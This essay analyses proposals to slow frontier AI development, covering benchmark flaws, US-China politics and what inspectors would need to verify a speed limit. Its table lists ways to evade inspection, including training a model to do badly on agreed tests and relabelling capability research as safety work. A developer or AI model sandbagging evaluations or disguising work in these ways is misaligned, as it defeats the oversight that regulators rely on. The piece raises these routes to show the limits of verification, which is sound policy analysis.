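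A benchmark can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI helped create, was for a time the main test of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark no longer measured that ability well. Models had seen some of the problems during training, so they could gain points by remembering answers. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them, about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model could therefore lose up to 16 percentage points for correct work. Epoch AI had to correct errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its set of hard mathematics questions.

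The owners of both benchmarks found and disclosed these mistakes, which is a reason to trust them. But OpenAI judged the coding test while competing on it. Sports leagues try to avoid letting competitors referee, and they also set the equipment rules before the season.

### The case against limits

President Trump rejected Amodei's call in September, answering that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

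If a lead could become permanent, coming second might be worse than any risk of going fast, and a limit would help whichever side broke it. Delay also harms everyone who would have benefited from the technology sooner. Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

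That condition is tight because the American lead is small. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. If American developers worked at half speed and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the lead would disappear in about 14 months, and the slowdown would have added only seven months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. The seven-month estimate may be too low, because Chinese companies learn from American releases and might also slow down if they had less to copy.

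Amodei's answer is to restrict China's access to advanced chips, which would lengthen the lead and leave more room for a slowdown. The same policy makes his third step harder, because a government that sees the limits as an attempt to hold it back has little reason to admit inspectors. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China threatened countermeasures. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep an American monopoly.

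American politics could change sooner than relations with China. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, so the next Congress may be more willing to pass a law, although the president can veto it.

### What an inspector would have to measure

A rule that relies only on contestants trusting one another would be a poor answer to Trump's objection. An inspector would need something to count, and each of the obvious measures is incomplete.

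| What the rule limits | What an inspector would need | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | A count of chips and records of how companies use them | Better methods, or chips rented abroad |
| Share of computing power spent on making models more capable | The purpose of each large computing job | Recording research as customer service or safety work |
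| Capability of the best model | Access to unreleased models and agreed tests | Training a model to do badly on the tests |
| How much research AI does without people | Internal records and interviews with staff | Keeping a person nominally in charge |

Chips are the easiest input to count, because advanced ones come from few factories and large data centres are hard to hide. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that counting them would not be enough. METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. A rule that only held the growth of training compute to its old rate would not have prevented this acceleration.

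The capability of the best model is closer to what matters, but outsiders see it late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that someone looking only at released models could still believe the rate of progress had barely changed, and that the acceleration was clear only when Anthropic's internal models were included.

Even with inside access, METR could only estimate that Anthropic's pace was between 1.5 and 2.8 times its earlier pace. If a rule had limited Anthropic to twice its earlier pace, METR could not have determined whether the company had complied.

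Violations of a stricter rule might take months to detect. Suppose every company had to halve the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and one company kept to the old pace. The index was uncertain by about 6 points either way for the leading models in June, and that company would need ten months to get 6 points above the limit. An inspector who ran identical tests on the company's successive models could probably notice sooner, since some of the errors would cancel. A delay of several months could still tempt firms to keep racing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

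Measuring how much research AI does on its own is harder still, because people disagree about what counts. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast. A speed limit on self-improvement would need a definition that did not depend on such estimates, and evaluators inside every company it covered. Anthropic has such a team and OpenAI has promised one. An agreement with China would also need inspectors in Chinese laboratories, and each government would have to decide how much of its own companies' work to show the other.
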